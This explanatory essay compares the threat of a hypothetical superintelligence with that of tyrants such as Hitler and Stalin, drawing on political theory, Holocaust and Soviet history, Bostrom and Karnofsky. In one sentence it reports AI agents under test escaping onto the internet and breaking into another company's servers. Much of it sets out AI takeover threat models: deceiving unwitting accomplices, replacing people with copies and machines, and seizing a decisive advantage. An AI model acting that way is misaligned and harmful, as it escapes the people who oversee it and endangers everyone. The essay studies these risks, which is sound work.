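# Whether a Superintelligent AI Would Be a Greater Threat Than a Human Tyrant

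## The question and what it turns on

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As of October 2026 no such system exists, and informed people differ by decades on when one might. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, thought it could arrive within ten years. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061, a slightly less demanding standard than superintelligence.

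Writers often compare the danger of a superintelligent AI to that of the worst human rulers, above all Hitler and Stalin. A tyrant, meaning here any ruler who holds power without effective legal limits, does nearly all his harm through other people. They staff his ministries and guard his camps, and they could refuse his orders, defect or overthrow him. The dispute is over whether a superintelligence would also depend on people who could turn against it.

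Sceptics argue that if a hostile government owned a superintelligence and had it invent superweapons, the danger would come from the government, as it does when a government builds nerve gas. The AI itself would be a program on a supercomputer, and they see no reason to fear it.

Part of the answer is that the program might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. It could then do harm without a hostile owner. But a program that aimed to kill everyone could not do so if it controlled nothing. The sceptic can therefore still ask how a program in a building would come to control anything outside it, and whether it would need people's cooperation to do so.

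### The argument and the reply

Those who think a superintelligence would be a special threat reason roughly as follows.

1. Every tyrant has depended on large numbers of people to plan, administer, guard, build and fight.
2. That dependence is a check on tyrants, because people can withhold their work or turn on the ruler. The ruler's own death is another.
3. A superintelligence could do the same work through copies of itself and through machines, and it would not age.
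4. These checks would therefore not hold against it.

The reply also starts from what power requires.

1. To rule or destroy on a large scale takes electricity, factories, weapons and people to run them.
2. A superintelligence would begin with none of these, because people own and run them all.
3. It could get them only by persuading, paying, threatening or deceiving people, which is how tyrants get them.
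4. It would therefore meet the resistance that tyrants meet, and would be dangerous in the way that they are.

The argument and the reply can both be partly true, since they describe different moments. The reply describes how a superintelligence would start out, while the argument concerns what it could become once it had machines of its own. The two sides disagree about whether an AI could get from that starting point to the later position, and whether people could stop it on the way. That depends on how well it could recruit people, how far machines could replace them and whether its copies would obey it. None of the premises settles the further question of how much worse the outcome could be than under a human ruler.

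The argument's second premise also needs some care. Foreign armies ended Hitler's rule and Stalin died in office, so followers brought down neither ruler. Followers' power to refuse may limit what a tyrant can do even if it never removes him.

Defenders of the reply can accept that a superintelligence would be dangerous, since their model of an ordinary threat is Stalin, who killed millions. Both sides also assume, for the sake of argument, that the AI is misaligned and seeks power. The likelihood of that is a separate dispute.

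One person may argue that frightening power in unpredictable hands is the normal state of human civilization, so AI belongs on the scale people already use for such power. Another may answer that no dictator so far has been immortal or able to copy himself with all his opinions and experience, and ask what Stalin would have done with those abilities. The first may then doubt that Stalin would have copied himself. This is a reasonable objection, because a man so suspicious of rivals might not have wanted a second Stalin.

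### Followers, accomplices and copies

A follower is a person who knowingly carries out a ruler's aims, out of belief, self-interest or fear. An accomplice is anyone whose work advances those aims, knowingly or not, so followers are one kind of accomplice. A concentration camp guard was a follower of Hitler. A technician who keeps a power station running would be an accomplice of any hostile AI whose computers used its electricity, even if she had never heard of the AI.

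Sceptics say that a superintelligence would need an army of accomplices, and they are very probably right, at least at the start. But those people could act as a check only to the extent that they found out whom they were helping, because an unwitting accomplice, unlike a follower, does not know there is anything to refuse. Tyrants also benefit from ignorance, but they have never been able to rely on it to run a whole state.

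An AI model is a very large file of numbers, and whoever holds the file can run instances of it, called copies, on as many suitable machines as they control. A tyrant has to recruit officials one by one, each with his own loyalties and ambitions, whereas copies start out identical. But they may not stay identical, and even if they do, they may not take orders from one another.

### Three senses of "special"

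People sometimes mean different things when they argue about whether AI is a special threat. They may mean that an AI could gain or hold power in new ways, for instance by ruling through machines, where every earlier ruler had to use people. They may mean that the worst harm it could do is greater, with human extinction as the extreme case. Or they may mean that humans would be unable to end its rule. Tyrants die, lose wars and fall to coups, whereas an AI takeover, as this report uses the term, is a seizure of control that humans can no longer reverse. The general term for a state of affairs that those living under it can no longer change is lock-in.

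Each of these claims can easily be true without the others. An AI that won followers as a demagogue does, and then had them release a plague, would cause unprecedented harm by familiar means. An AI that governed mildly through robots for ten thousand years might kill fewer people than Stalin did and still leave people no way to end its rule. Governments with large nuclear arsenals can already do extreme harm, so that capacity is not unique to AI. A sceptic who shows that an AI would have to recruit people has therefore answered the claim about new means but not the other two.

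A superintelligence could be a special kind of threat without being a greater one, because the size of a threat depends on its probability as well as the harm it would do. Tyrants already exist and superintelligence does not, so someone could consistently believe that a superintelligence would differ in kind from any tyrant and still consider tyrants the more pressing worry.

### Cognitive and physical work

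A ruler's followers do cognitive work (planning, persuading, administering and programming) and physical work (guarding, building, repairing and fighting). Stalin's grain campaign needed both. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) describes how central planners set targets for what each region should grow and hand over, and published them in 1928 in the First Five Year Plan. The state then needed people to take the grain from peasants who resisted, and to stop hungry people from leaving.

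The physical work of killing can also wear on those who do it. Delport (2022), reviewing Alex Kay's *Empire of Destruction* (2021), a history of Nazi mass killing, recounts that Heinrich Himmler and Reinhard Heydrich told subordinates to find a method less burdensome for the killers than shooting. They feared that men who shot civilians of all ages would be unable to return to ordinary life. This fear proved unfounded for most of the killers.

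An AI might replace followers in cognitive work long before it could replace them in physical work, because cognitive work is increasingly done on computers, where AI programs already run. Present systems do some of this work. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI unexpectedly got onto the internet and spent days breaking into another company's servers. The agents did the planning and programming this required, but people still supplied the electricity and maintained the machines.

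If AI can do cognitive work long before it can do physical work, an AI, or a ruler who owned one, could go years without needing clerks and propagandists while still needing soldiers, electricians and miners. The reply would be strongest in that period, but it could still fail, because persuasion is cognitive work and an AI might be very good at recruiting soldiers before it could fight. The boundary between the two kinds of work is also less sharp than the definitions make it. A program that flies an armed drone is fighting, though people have so far had to build, arm and repair the drone.

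### The death tolls of the two regimes

Any claim that an AI could do more harm than Hitler or Stalin needs a baseline, and historians have a fairly good one for both regimes. Estimates of the number killed under Stalin ran to twenty million or more until Soviet records became available in the 1990s, when historians lowered them sharply. In *Who was worse, Hitler or Stalin?* (The New York Review of Books, 2011), the historian Timothy Snyder used the new evidence to compare the regimes on equal terms, excluding battlefield deaths for both. The table lists his figures beside Kay's and those from Ellman's *Soviet Repression Statistics* (2002), which weighs secret-police records against census data.

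| Regime | What the figure covers | Deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | Noncombatants whom the Germans killed deliberately | about 11 million | The New York Review of Books |
| Nazi Germany | The same, plus foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and the camps | more than 12 million | The New York Review of Books |
| Nazi Germany | Civilians and other noncombatants who died through deliberate policies of mass murder | about 13 million | Kay |
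| Soviet Union | Deaths by shooting, in detention and in deportation, from 1921 | at least 3–3.5 million | Ellman |
| Soviet Union under Stalin | Civilians whom the state killed deliberately | about 6 million | The New York Review of Books |
| Soviet Union under Stalin | The same, plus foreseeable deaths | about 9 million | The New York Review of Books |
| Soviet Union | All excess deaths, 1926–39, famine included | about 10 million | Ellman |

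The figures for German killings are close together. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?* lists victims by group, including six million Jews, around 3.3 million Soviet prisoners of war and around 1.8 million non-Jewish Poles. With the smaller groups, the list adds up to roughly 12 million. The list excludes civilians whom the Germans killed in what they called reprisals and anti-partisan measures. Delport, using Kay's categories, gives one million for preventive terror and reprisals, which is about the difference between the two totals, though the two lists divide up the victims differently.

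The Soviet figures vary much more widely, mostly because of famine deaths, which Ellman's lowest figure excludes. That figure is also a minimum because camp officials released prisoners who were about to die, and in 1943 the head of the camp system forbade his staff to count the deaths of released prisoners in the camps' mortality statistics. Ellman thinks better statistics cannot settle whether famine victims belong in the total, because that is a judgement about responsibility. He cites the historian Stephen Wheatcroft's distinction between murder and manslaughter. By Wheatcroft's count, the state deliberately killed about a million people, and about two million others whom it had arrested or deported died of criminal neglect.

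Snyder, by contrast, counts the roughly 3.3 million people who starved in Soviet Ukraine in 1932 and 1933 as victims of a deliberate killing policy, and they make up more than half of his six million. Other historians blame bad weather and a failed harvest, and nobody has found a document in which Stalin orders a famine in Ukraine.

Markevich and colleagues studied the famine of 1932–33, which they estimate killed about seven million people, using province-level data from Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. They found that Ukraine had grown enough grain in 1932 to feed itself. When two provinces had the same harvest, the state took more grain from the one with the larger share of ethnic Ukrainians, and more people died there. They calculate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else, famine deaths in Ukraine would have been 92% lower. This is strong evidence that policy decided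 who starved, but weaker evidence about what Stalin intended, so counts limited to intended deaths will still vary by several million.

For a comparison with AI, the exact death toll matters less than its order of magnitude. On Snyder's wider count, the two regimes killed about 21 million noncombatants, or roughly one in a hundred people then alive. They needed many people to do it. Delport reports that more than 500,000 people, most of them German and Austrian men, took part in the Holocaust alone.

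## How human tyrants depend on other people

Both sides in the dispute accept that a human ruler cannot govern alone. The best-known statements of this idea come from Étienne de La Boétie in the sixteenth century, David Hume in the eighteenth and Hannah Arendt in the twentieth. The three differed over which people a tyrant needs and what keeps those people obedient.

### Borrowed eyes and arms

*The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, which La Boétie wrote as a student in the early 1550s, asks why whole nations put up with one man who has no power except what they give him. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, like anyone else, so he needs other people, most of them his subjects too, to spy on his subjects and beat them. La Boétie therefore thought that nobody needed to fight the tyrant. His advice, in the English translation *Anti-Dictator*, was "Resolve to serve no more, and you are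 at once freed."

Refusing to obey a tyrant works only if a great many people do it at once. A guard who is the only one to refuse to fire will probably suffer for it and change nothing. La Boétie made refusal sound easier than it is because he wrote about a nation as if it had a single will.

Later in the essay, La Boétie gave a more useful account of how a tyranny works. He thought armed guards were mostly for show, and that four or five men the tyrant listened to kept the country in bondage to him. Six hundred people under them profited from their favour and gave six thousand others posts in the provinces and the treasury. Below those, a hundred thousand people, or even millions, had a smaller stake. People in this chain put up with mistreatment from above because they could mistreat those below. La Boétie thought that, if one counted every favour, large or small, almost as many people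 gained from a tyranny as would have welcomed liberty.

The numbers are only illustrative, but a tyrant's dependence on the people closest to him explains why he has most to fear from them. La Boétie claimed that guards killed more Roman emperors than they saved, and that favourites killed most dictators of earlier times. The favourites knew from experience that the tyrant could turn on any of them.

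Hume argued in his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government* that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion, because force is always on the side of the governed. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects against their wishes, but had to lead the soldiers who did the driving, his mamluks or praetorian guard, by their opinion.

Hume used "opinion" to mean people's beliefs that a government benefits them, that the ruler has a right to power and that property belongs to those who hold it. He argued that a ruler's authority cannot start with fear or pay, though guards may obey for either reason. A tyrant can overpower few people by himself, so soldiers fear him because they expect other soldiers to carry out his orders. People will serve for a reward only if they believe that the ruler has, or will soon have, the authority to give it.

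Hume added that a tyrant's power may rest on "the presumed opinion of others". Every guard may privately hate the ruler and still obey if each believes the others will. The ruler depends on his guards, but no guard acting alone can use that dependence against him. Such a regime can last for decades and then collapse within days if the guards stop expecting one another to obey.

### Arendt's exception for robot soldiers

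Two centuries later, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) considered whether modern weapons had changed rulers' dependence on other people. In *Reflections on Violence*, an essay she expanded into the book *On Violence*, she distinguished power from violence. Power, in her sense, arises when people act together, so it always needs a large group, while violence needs tools and can, up to a point, do without one.

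Hannah Arendt argued that governments have always been so much better armed than their subjects that technical improvements make hardly any difference. Revolutions still succeed, because the advantage lasts only while soldiers and police obey. When they stop, the weapons can change hands, as they did within hours in the Hungarian revolution of 1956. She applied the same reasoning to slavery. Slaves always outnumbered their masters, who kept control because they were organized and stood by one another.

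Arendt concluded that no government had ever rested on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler needed the support of the secret police and its network of informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, because they would eliminate the human factor and might let one man destroy whomever he pleased by pushing a button.

In the same essay she quoted a forecast that robot soldiers would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". The forecast was wrong, but her exception does not depend on the date. The exception is narrow, however, because robot soldiers would replace only the people who kill. A ruler with robot soldiers would still need informers, or some substitute, to do the cognitive work of finding out whom to kill.

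In an essay on drones, *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (Hannah Arendt Center, 2013), Roger Berkowitz acknowledged that machines also need people to build, program and maintain them. He did not think this restored the old check on rulers, because programmers and electricians can justify doing their jobs far more easily than soldiers and secret agents can. That seems right, especially when the workers don't know they are helping a tyrant.

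Arendt also recognized limits to what resistance can achieve while soldiers still obey. Gandhi's non-violent campaign succeeded against Britain, but she thought that against Stalin's Russia or Hitler's Germany it would have ended in massacre and submission. Only the people who carry out a tyrant's orders can stop him by refusing, and most of his victims are not among them.

### What loyalty costs

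Hume's argument explains why a ruler needs his guards' support, but not how much he has to give them in return. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and their colleagues developed selectorate theory to answer that question. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* defines the two quantities on which the theory is based. The selectorate, of size S, is the set of people with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition its central committee.

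*Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, contains a version of the model simple enough to solve by hand. A leader and a challenger each propose how to spend a budget R. The leader loses power if even one member of his coalition defects to the challenger. Members keep their places if the leader survives, but if the challenger wins, he forms a new coalition, and everyone in the selectorate has the same chance, W/S, of a place in it.

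Suppose that the two rivals can offer only private payments. The price of loyalty then follows in three steps.

1. The challenger promises to spend the whole budget on his coalition, so each member would receive R/W.
2. A current supporter who defects has only a W/S chance of being one of those members. On average he can expect W/S × R/W, which equals R/S.
3. The leader keeps his supporters by paying each of them slightly more than R/S. That costs him about (W/S) × R in all, and he can keep the rest.

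If a party has 100,000 members, a winning coalition of 500 and a budget of $1 billion, a challenger can promise $2 million to each member of his future coalition. But each of the leader's current supporters has only a 1 in 200 chance of getting that money, so the promise is worth $10,000 to him. The leader can buy the loyalty of all 500 for a little over $5 million, about 0.5% of the budget. The table shows the same calculation for two other regimes with the same budget.

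| Regime | Selectorate (S) | Winning coalition (W) | Chance of a place (W/S) | Expected gain from defecting | Leader's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party state | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% | $10,000 | $5 million |
| Military junta | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | $1 million | $500 million |
| Broad-based regime | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50% | $10,000 | $500 million |

The leader of the junta needs the same number of supporters as the party leader but pays them a hundred times as much, because his officers would have an even chance of a place in a rival's circle. A dictator can therefore gain by enrolling party members he never intends to reward, since each of them could replace someone in his circle. La Boétie wrote that Julius Caesar enlarged the senate and created new offices to gain supporters. In the selectorate model, these changes would also have reduced what Caesar had to pay his existing supporters.

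The formula's main simplification is that everyone has the same chance of a place in the ruling coalition. A general whose troops hold the capital can demand his place before he moves, so his loyalty will cost far more than the formula implies. Harvard Growth Lab's recorded talk *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* adds that a challenger can pay a defector a lump sum immediately, which leaves only the later payments in doubt. It also notes that rulers learn over time which supporters feel the most affinity with them and drop the others, so those who remain can be more confident of staying.

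The simple version also leaves out belief and fear. A failed plotter usually risks prison or death, so a ruler should be able to keep people loyal with smaller rewards than the formula suggests. But this holds only if loyal people are safe, which is not the case under some rulers.

The slides also cover public goods, such as roads, which benefit everyone whether or not they support the leader. Suppose a road costs 10,000 units and is worth one unit to each citizen. A leader with 500 supporters can please them more by dividing the 10,000 units among them, which gives each of them 20. A leader with 50,000 supporters could give each only a fifth of a unit, so he does better to build the road. People outside the coalition receive only public goods. In the model, a ruler who needs 500 people has a reason to keep them content but no reason to care what happens to anyone else.

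The theory is hard to test because nobody can directly observe the size of a winning coalition. Researchers estimate it from indices of democracy, so a finding about coalitions may really be a finding about democracy. The theory's prediction about illness is more distinctive. Supporters are loyal because they expect future rewards, which a dying leader cannot deliver, so illness should weaken their loyalty. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) used new data on leaders' health and found that chronic illness affects the chance and timing of their removal, especially in small-coalition systems. If this is right, a tyrant's mortality weakens him before he dies. A ruler who did not age would not have this difficulty in promising future rewards.

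### How dictators lose office

The best evidence that followers can remove rulers comes from political scientist Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), which counts 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The count excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. Of the 303 leaders whose manner of fall Svolik could establish, regime insiders removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

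Svolik's insiders include members of the government and the dictator's inner circle as well as soldiers and police. They remain the largest group even when he excludes leaders who lasted less than a year. This broadly matches La Boétie's account, in which the danger comes from the few people near the ruler. But the count covers only rulers who fell in these ways, so we cannot use it to estimate how likely insiders are to remove a particular dictator. It also doesn't show the insiders' motives. Leonid Brezhnev's removal of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 counts as a coup by insiders, but it did not make Soviet citizens any freer.

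German officers tried and failed to kill Hitler with a bomb in July 1944. Some dictators become almost impossible for their allies to remove, and Svolik's account of how this happens fits Stalin well. A dictator often begins as the first among equals. No court can enforce a bargain between him and his allies, so they can hold him to it only by threatening to overthrow him. He may take a little more power than they agreed. Because the allies cannot be sure a rebellion would succeed, they may let it pass. Each time this happens, he becomes harder to remove, until they are no longer able to do it.

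Svolik calls such rulers established autocrats and expects them to be rare. Their rule usually ends for reasons unrelated to their allies. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign invasion brought down Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi.

An established autocrat still needs guards, officials and engineers, but he no longer needs any particular one of them. Stalin could have an official shot because someone else would take the post and carry out the next order. Arendt thought that terror against a ruler's own supporters has a limit. In her view, Soviet officials ended the terror after Stalin's death because they realized that continuing it would paralyse the country. If so, the state's need for working officials restrained the terror only after Stalin died.

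Some rulers also change how many people they depend on. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) argues that leaders liberalize when they mainly fear a revolution and concentrate power when they mainly fear a coup. In the selectorate model, supporters in a smaller coalition are more loyal because a lost place is harder to regain. A ruler who replaced his guards with machines would depend on even fewer people.

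Rank-and-file followers can also bring a ruler down very quickly. In December 1989, after nearly a decade of severe shortages, riots broke out in the Romanian town of Timişoara. The dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu planned to condemn the riots at a rally in Bucharest, but the crowd of roughly 100,000 demanded that he step down. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. As Svolik recounts, protests then spread across the country and the army refused to keep using force against the population. Within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest, and after a summary military trial soldiers executed him and his wife.

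Hume's remark about presumed opinion helps explain why this happened so quickly. An open revolt in the capital showed everyone in the regime at once how many people had stopped obeying, and a soldier who doubted that his comrades would fire had much less reason to fire himself. But the army had served Ceauşescu for more than twenty years before it refused, and it had already used force, so its refusal came too late for the first victims.

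Followers who can remove a tyrant can also install another or become one themselves, so the fall of a dictator need not end the dictatorship. *Autocratic Breakdown* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) distinguishes three outcomes: the regime survives under a new leader, the country democratizes, or a new autocracy takes over. When Zine Ben Ali fled Tunisia in 2011 after weeks of protest, civilian and military elites who had supported him cooperated in moving the country towards democracy. Similar protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979, but an autocracy under Muslim clerics replaced him.

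### The policemen at Józefów

The Romanian army refused orders to use force. On 13 July 1942, German policemen in the Polish village of Józefów had their commander's permission to refuse to kill, but most of them killed anyway.

*One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) reconstructs the massacre from the postwar interrogations of 210 former members of Reserve Police Battalion 101. Such battalions had about 500 men each. The battalion's rank and file were mostly dock workers, truck drivers and other working-class men from Hamburg, with an average age of 39. They had grown up before the Nazis came to power, and about a quarter of them were party members. They were ordered to send the young Jewish men of Józefów to a work camp and shoot the town's other Jews, about 1,500 women, children and elderly people.

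The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, gave the order at dawn with tears in his eyes. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward, and an officer began to berate him. Trapp silenced the officer, and ten or twelve other men then stepped forward. Those who stepped forward, between 2% and 3% of the battalion of 500, handed in their rifles and waited for another assignment.

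More men dropped out during the day. Some asked their sergeants for other duties, some kept busy around the trucks, and some shot one or two people and could not continue. Most kept shooting until dusk, by which time the battalion had killed about 1,500 people. *Ordinary Men* (1992), Browning's book about the battalion, estimates that perhaps 10% of the men, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers.

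Fear of punishment does not explain this well. The men who had held back at Józefów could mostly stay out of later killings if they wished. One of them got extra guard duty and no promotion. A lieutenant who had refused to take part got the transfer to Hamburg he asked for and was later promoted. Browning adds that, in forty-five years and hundreds of postwar trials, no defendant or defence lawyer documented a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians led to the dire punishment that defendants said was inevitable.

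The killers' own accounts are less reliable, because the men gave them to investigators two decades later and had good reason to excuse themselves. Many claimed not to have heard Trapp's offer. Some of those who admitted hearing it said they had not wanted to look like cowards. Several of the men who refused said they had civilian trades to return to and did not care about a police career, which suggests that ambition kept others shooting. The interrogators hardly asked about antisemitism, and Browning reaches no conclusion about its role.

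He knew of no other commander who made such an offer, so Józefów was not typical. But he concluded that the offer made no difference to the outcome, since the battalion killed the people it had orders to kill. Plenty of men remained to do the shooting after others dropped out. Refusals would have stopped the massacre only if far more men had refused and the regime had been unable to send anyone else.

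The regime also learned to ask less of each man. In later operations the policemen mostly surrounded ghettos and guarded the route to the trains. Auxiliaries whom the SS had recruited from prisoner-of-war camps drove people out of their homes, and the killing took place out of sight at Treblinka. Years later the policemen described these deportations with almost no sense of having taken part. They were still followers in the full sense, since they knew what the trains were for, but dividing the work had made it easier for them to keep taking part.

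The killing did not take up much of Germany's manpower either. According to Browning, about three-quarters or more of the Holocaust's victims were still alive in mid-March 1942, and about the same proportion were dead eleven months later. During those months Germany diverted almost no regular military forces to clearing the Polish ghettos. It used police battalions of middle-aged reservists along with the auxiliaries, and the death camps needed very few staff. Hundreds of thousands of people helped carry out the Holocaust as a whole, but its most lethal phase depended on far fewer, most of whom the regime could easily have replaced.

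### What followers did not prevent

Hitler had never relied on the support of the Jews of Józefów, so they had none to withdraw. La Boétie, who had seen a similar difficulty, thought it strange that nations obeyed a tyrant of their own, but not that they obeyed one imposed on them after a lost war, as Athens obeyed the Thirty Tyrants. A conqueror brings his followers with him. The people he rules can refuse to work or pay taxes, but if he wants them dead, their refusal gives him no reason to stop.

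The selectorate model implies something similar about a ruler's own subjects. A tyrant has to satisfy the people whose support he needs, and he can starve or shoot others as long as those supporters tolerate it. *How Dictatorships Work*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, reports that dictatorships rule roughly 40% of the world's nations but have carried out nearly 85% of mass killings by governments since the fall of the Berlin Wall. These figures are consistent with the model, but they don't prove that relying on a small coalition of supporters causes mass killing, because dictatorships may differ from other countries in other ways that make it more likely. They do show that needing followers has not stopped dictators from killing on a large scale.

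Followers have been much better at removing rulers than at protecting the people those rulers wanted to kill. If a superintelligence could rule without followers, the clearest loss would be this way of ending its rule. Hitler and Stalin found enough people willing to kill others, but they probably could not have found enough to kill everyone, because the followers and their own families would have been among the victims.

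## The case that a superintelligence differs in kind

Tyrants need followers to rule, and those followers are best placed to remove them. People who consider a superintelligence a special threat think it could rule without this weakness. In its strongest form, their argument has four steps.

1. A tyrant's power is other people's work.
2. Those people can refuse to work for him or turn on him, and this is the main check on his power.
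3. A superintelligence could do the same work itself, using copies for the cognitive work and machines for the physical work.
4. The main check on tyrants would therefore fail against a superintelligence.

The historical evidence for the first two steps is good. Followers have been better at removing tyrants than at protecting the tyrants' victims, but the argument requires only that tyrants face this check from their followers, however poorly it works, and that a superintelligence would escape it.

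The case therefore rests mostly on the claim that a superintelligence could do the work itself. Taken literally, this would require what the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that run factories, mines, chip plants and robots without any human labour. If a plague killed everyone, such systems could keep the power stations going, repair whatever broke and continue to expand. No such systems exist, and AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* (TAI is short for transformative AI) points out that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts.

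Defenders of the argument can show most of what they want with a weaker claim, that a superintelligence would have to replace only those workers who could use their position to stop it. People who did not know they were helping it, such as electricians unaware of what their power station was supplying, could work for it for years without having any power over it. Defenders usually describe an AI that first relies on such people and later builds machines that make them unnecessary. The difficult part for the AI would be making this transition before anyone stopped it.

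Followers are also not the only possible check. A superintelligence might face hostile states, rival AIs, or owners who could switch it off.

### How a small lead could become decisive

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the first superintelligence might have no serious rivals. It might gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. He compared six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, including the atomic bomb and human spaceflight. The second country succeeded between one month and about five years after the first. If AI projects are similarly spaced, whether the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage would depend on how much it could achieve in that time.

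That depends on how fast the technology is improving. If a system's capability doubles every 18 months, a project that is six months ahead has a system only about 1.3 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same six months make the leader's system 64 times as capable. Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

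Optimization power is the effort and skill going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. The system then begins to contribute more than they do, at a point Bostrom calls the crossover, and from then on each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. In one of his illustrations, capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover, but the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months the system is a thousand times as capable. Bostrom did not offer this as a forecast, and it requires the system to become easier to improve as it becomes more capable, which may not happen.

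He also worked through a case in which one project starts six months after another. Each needs nine months to go from human-level AI to the crossover, and three more to reach a strong superintelligence. The leader finishes after twelve months, three months before its rival reaches the crossover. During those three months, the leader has a superintelligence while the rival's system still depends mainly on human engineers, so the leader could use the time to disable it.

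Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. He pointed out that new technologies usually spread, because their owners gain most by selling or leasing them widely. A team with a budget of $1 billion would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and a project with $100 billion would still need a hundredfold rise. Another member of the group replied that a project might only need to be stronger than the world's armies. Christiano thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with seizing everyone else's.

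He did accept that a very fast jump in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but he thought such a jump unlikely. The disagreement is therefore mainly about speed, and evidence from slower periods of AI progress cannot settle it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies the same reasoning to the United States and China. It suggests that a small lead could widen quickly once one side automates its AI research, but that no milestone would guarantee victory to the side that reached it a week early. China would probably keep its independence if its systems stayed nearly as good as America's.

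### Why human groups hold back

A country or company might hold a decisive advantage and never use it. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both supported preventive nuclear war then, but the American government never launched one. The United States may not have had a decisive advantage, though. A member of Grace's reading group noted that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled it.

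Bostrom gave several reasons why people in such a position hold back, and argued that these reasons might not apply to an AI. The one most relevant to tyranny is the difficulty of internal coordination. Suppose a hundred conspirators can seize power. Sixty of them could exclude the other forty. But then thirty-five of the sixty could exclude the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could exclude the last fifteen. Each of the original hundred has reason to fear being excluded, and so has reason to uphold the existing rules. The dictators Svolik studied, and their allies, faced the same danger after they had taken power.

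Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that was a single unified agent would not have this problem, because its parts need not have preferences of their own. It could also keep a secret more easily than a human organization such as a company or an army, where a rival could hire or bribe disgruntled members.

An AI might also be more willing than a human to take large risks. Few people would bet everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, because losing it all would hurt them more than doubling it would help. But an AI might have goals for which twice the resources are exactly twice as good, so the bet would be worth taking at anything better than even odds. Such an AI might therefore try to seize control when a human government with the same chance of success would not. Finally, a first strike in the 1940s would have killed enormous numbers of people, whereas a much larger technological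 lead might allow its holder to disarm everyone else without killing anyone, removing one of the strongest reasons for restraint.

The claim about coordination holds only if the AI is a single agent. Grace observed that an AI's running instances might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because different people controlled them and they did not act as a unit. If copies of a model came to want different things, or reported on one another, they would face the same problem as the hundred conspirators.

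### Three hundred million copies

Bostrom's account requires a system far more capable than any person. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that systems with roughly human abilities could also defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He imagined a model that could do anything a remote worker could do on a computer, and estimated how many copies its owner could run.

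The estimate uses the fact that creating a model takes far more computation than running it.

1. Karnofsky assumed that training the model, which happens once, would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations.
2. He assumed that running one copy would take about 10^14 operations per second.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds, so the computation used for training could run one copy for about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year.

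That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves. The number of copies that could run at once also depends on how long training takes. If it took a year, the same machines could run about 300 million copies at once. Training in a hundred days would require faster machines, which could run more than a billion.

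Karnofsky based his assumptions on a report by Cotra that estimated how much computation future AI would need, and such estimates could be wrong by a large factor. If each copy needed ten times as much computation, the total would fall to 30 million. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a developer might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run copies with. Karnofsky replied that anyone who had raised the money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once it had worked. Readers also suggested that an AI that kept learning while it worked might use far more computation than one that had finished training. This could greatly reduce the number of copies, and Karnofsky's calculation does not include it.

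Even a small fraction of Karnofsky's 300 million copies would be a large workforce. A company running 30,000 copies at once would have as many workers as a large firm, though that number would have to double about thirteen times to reach 300 million.

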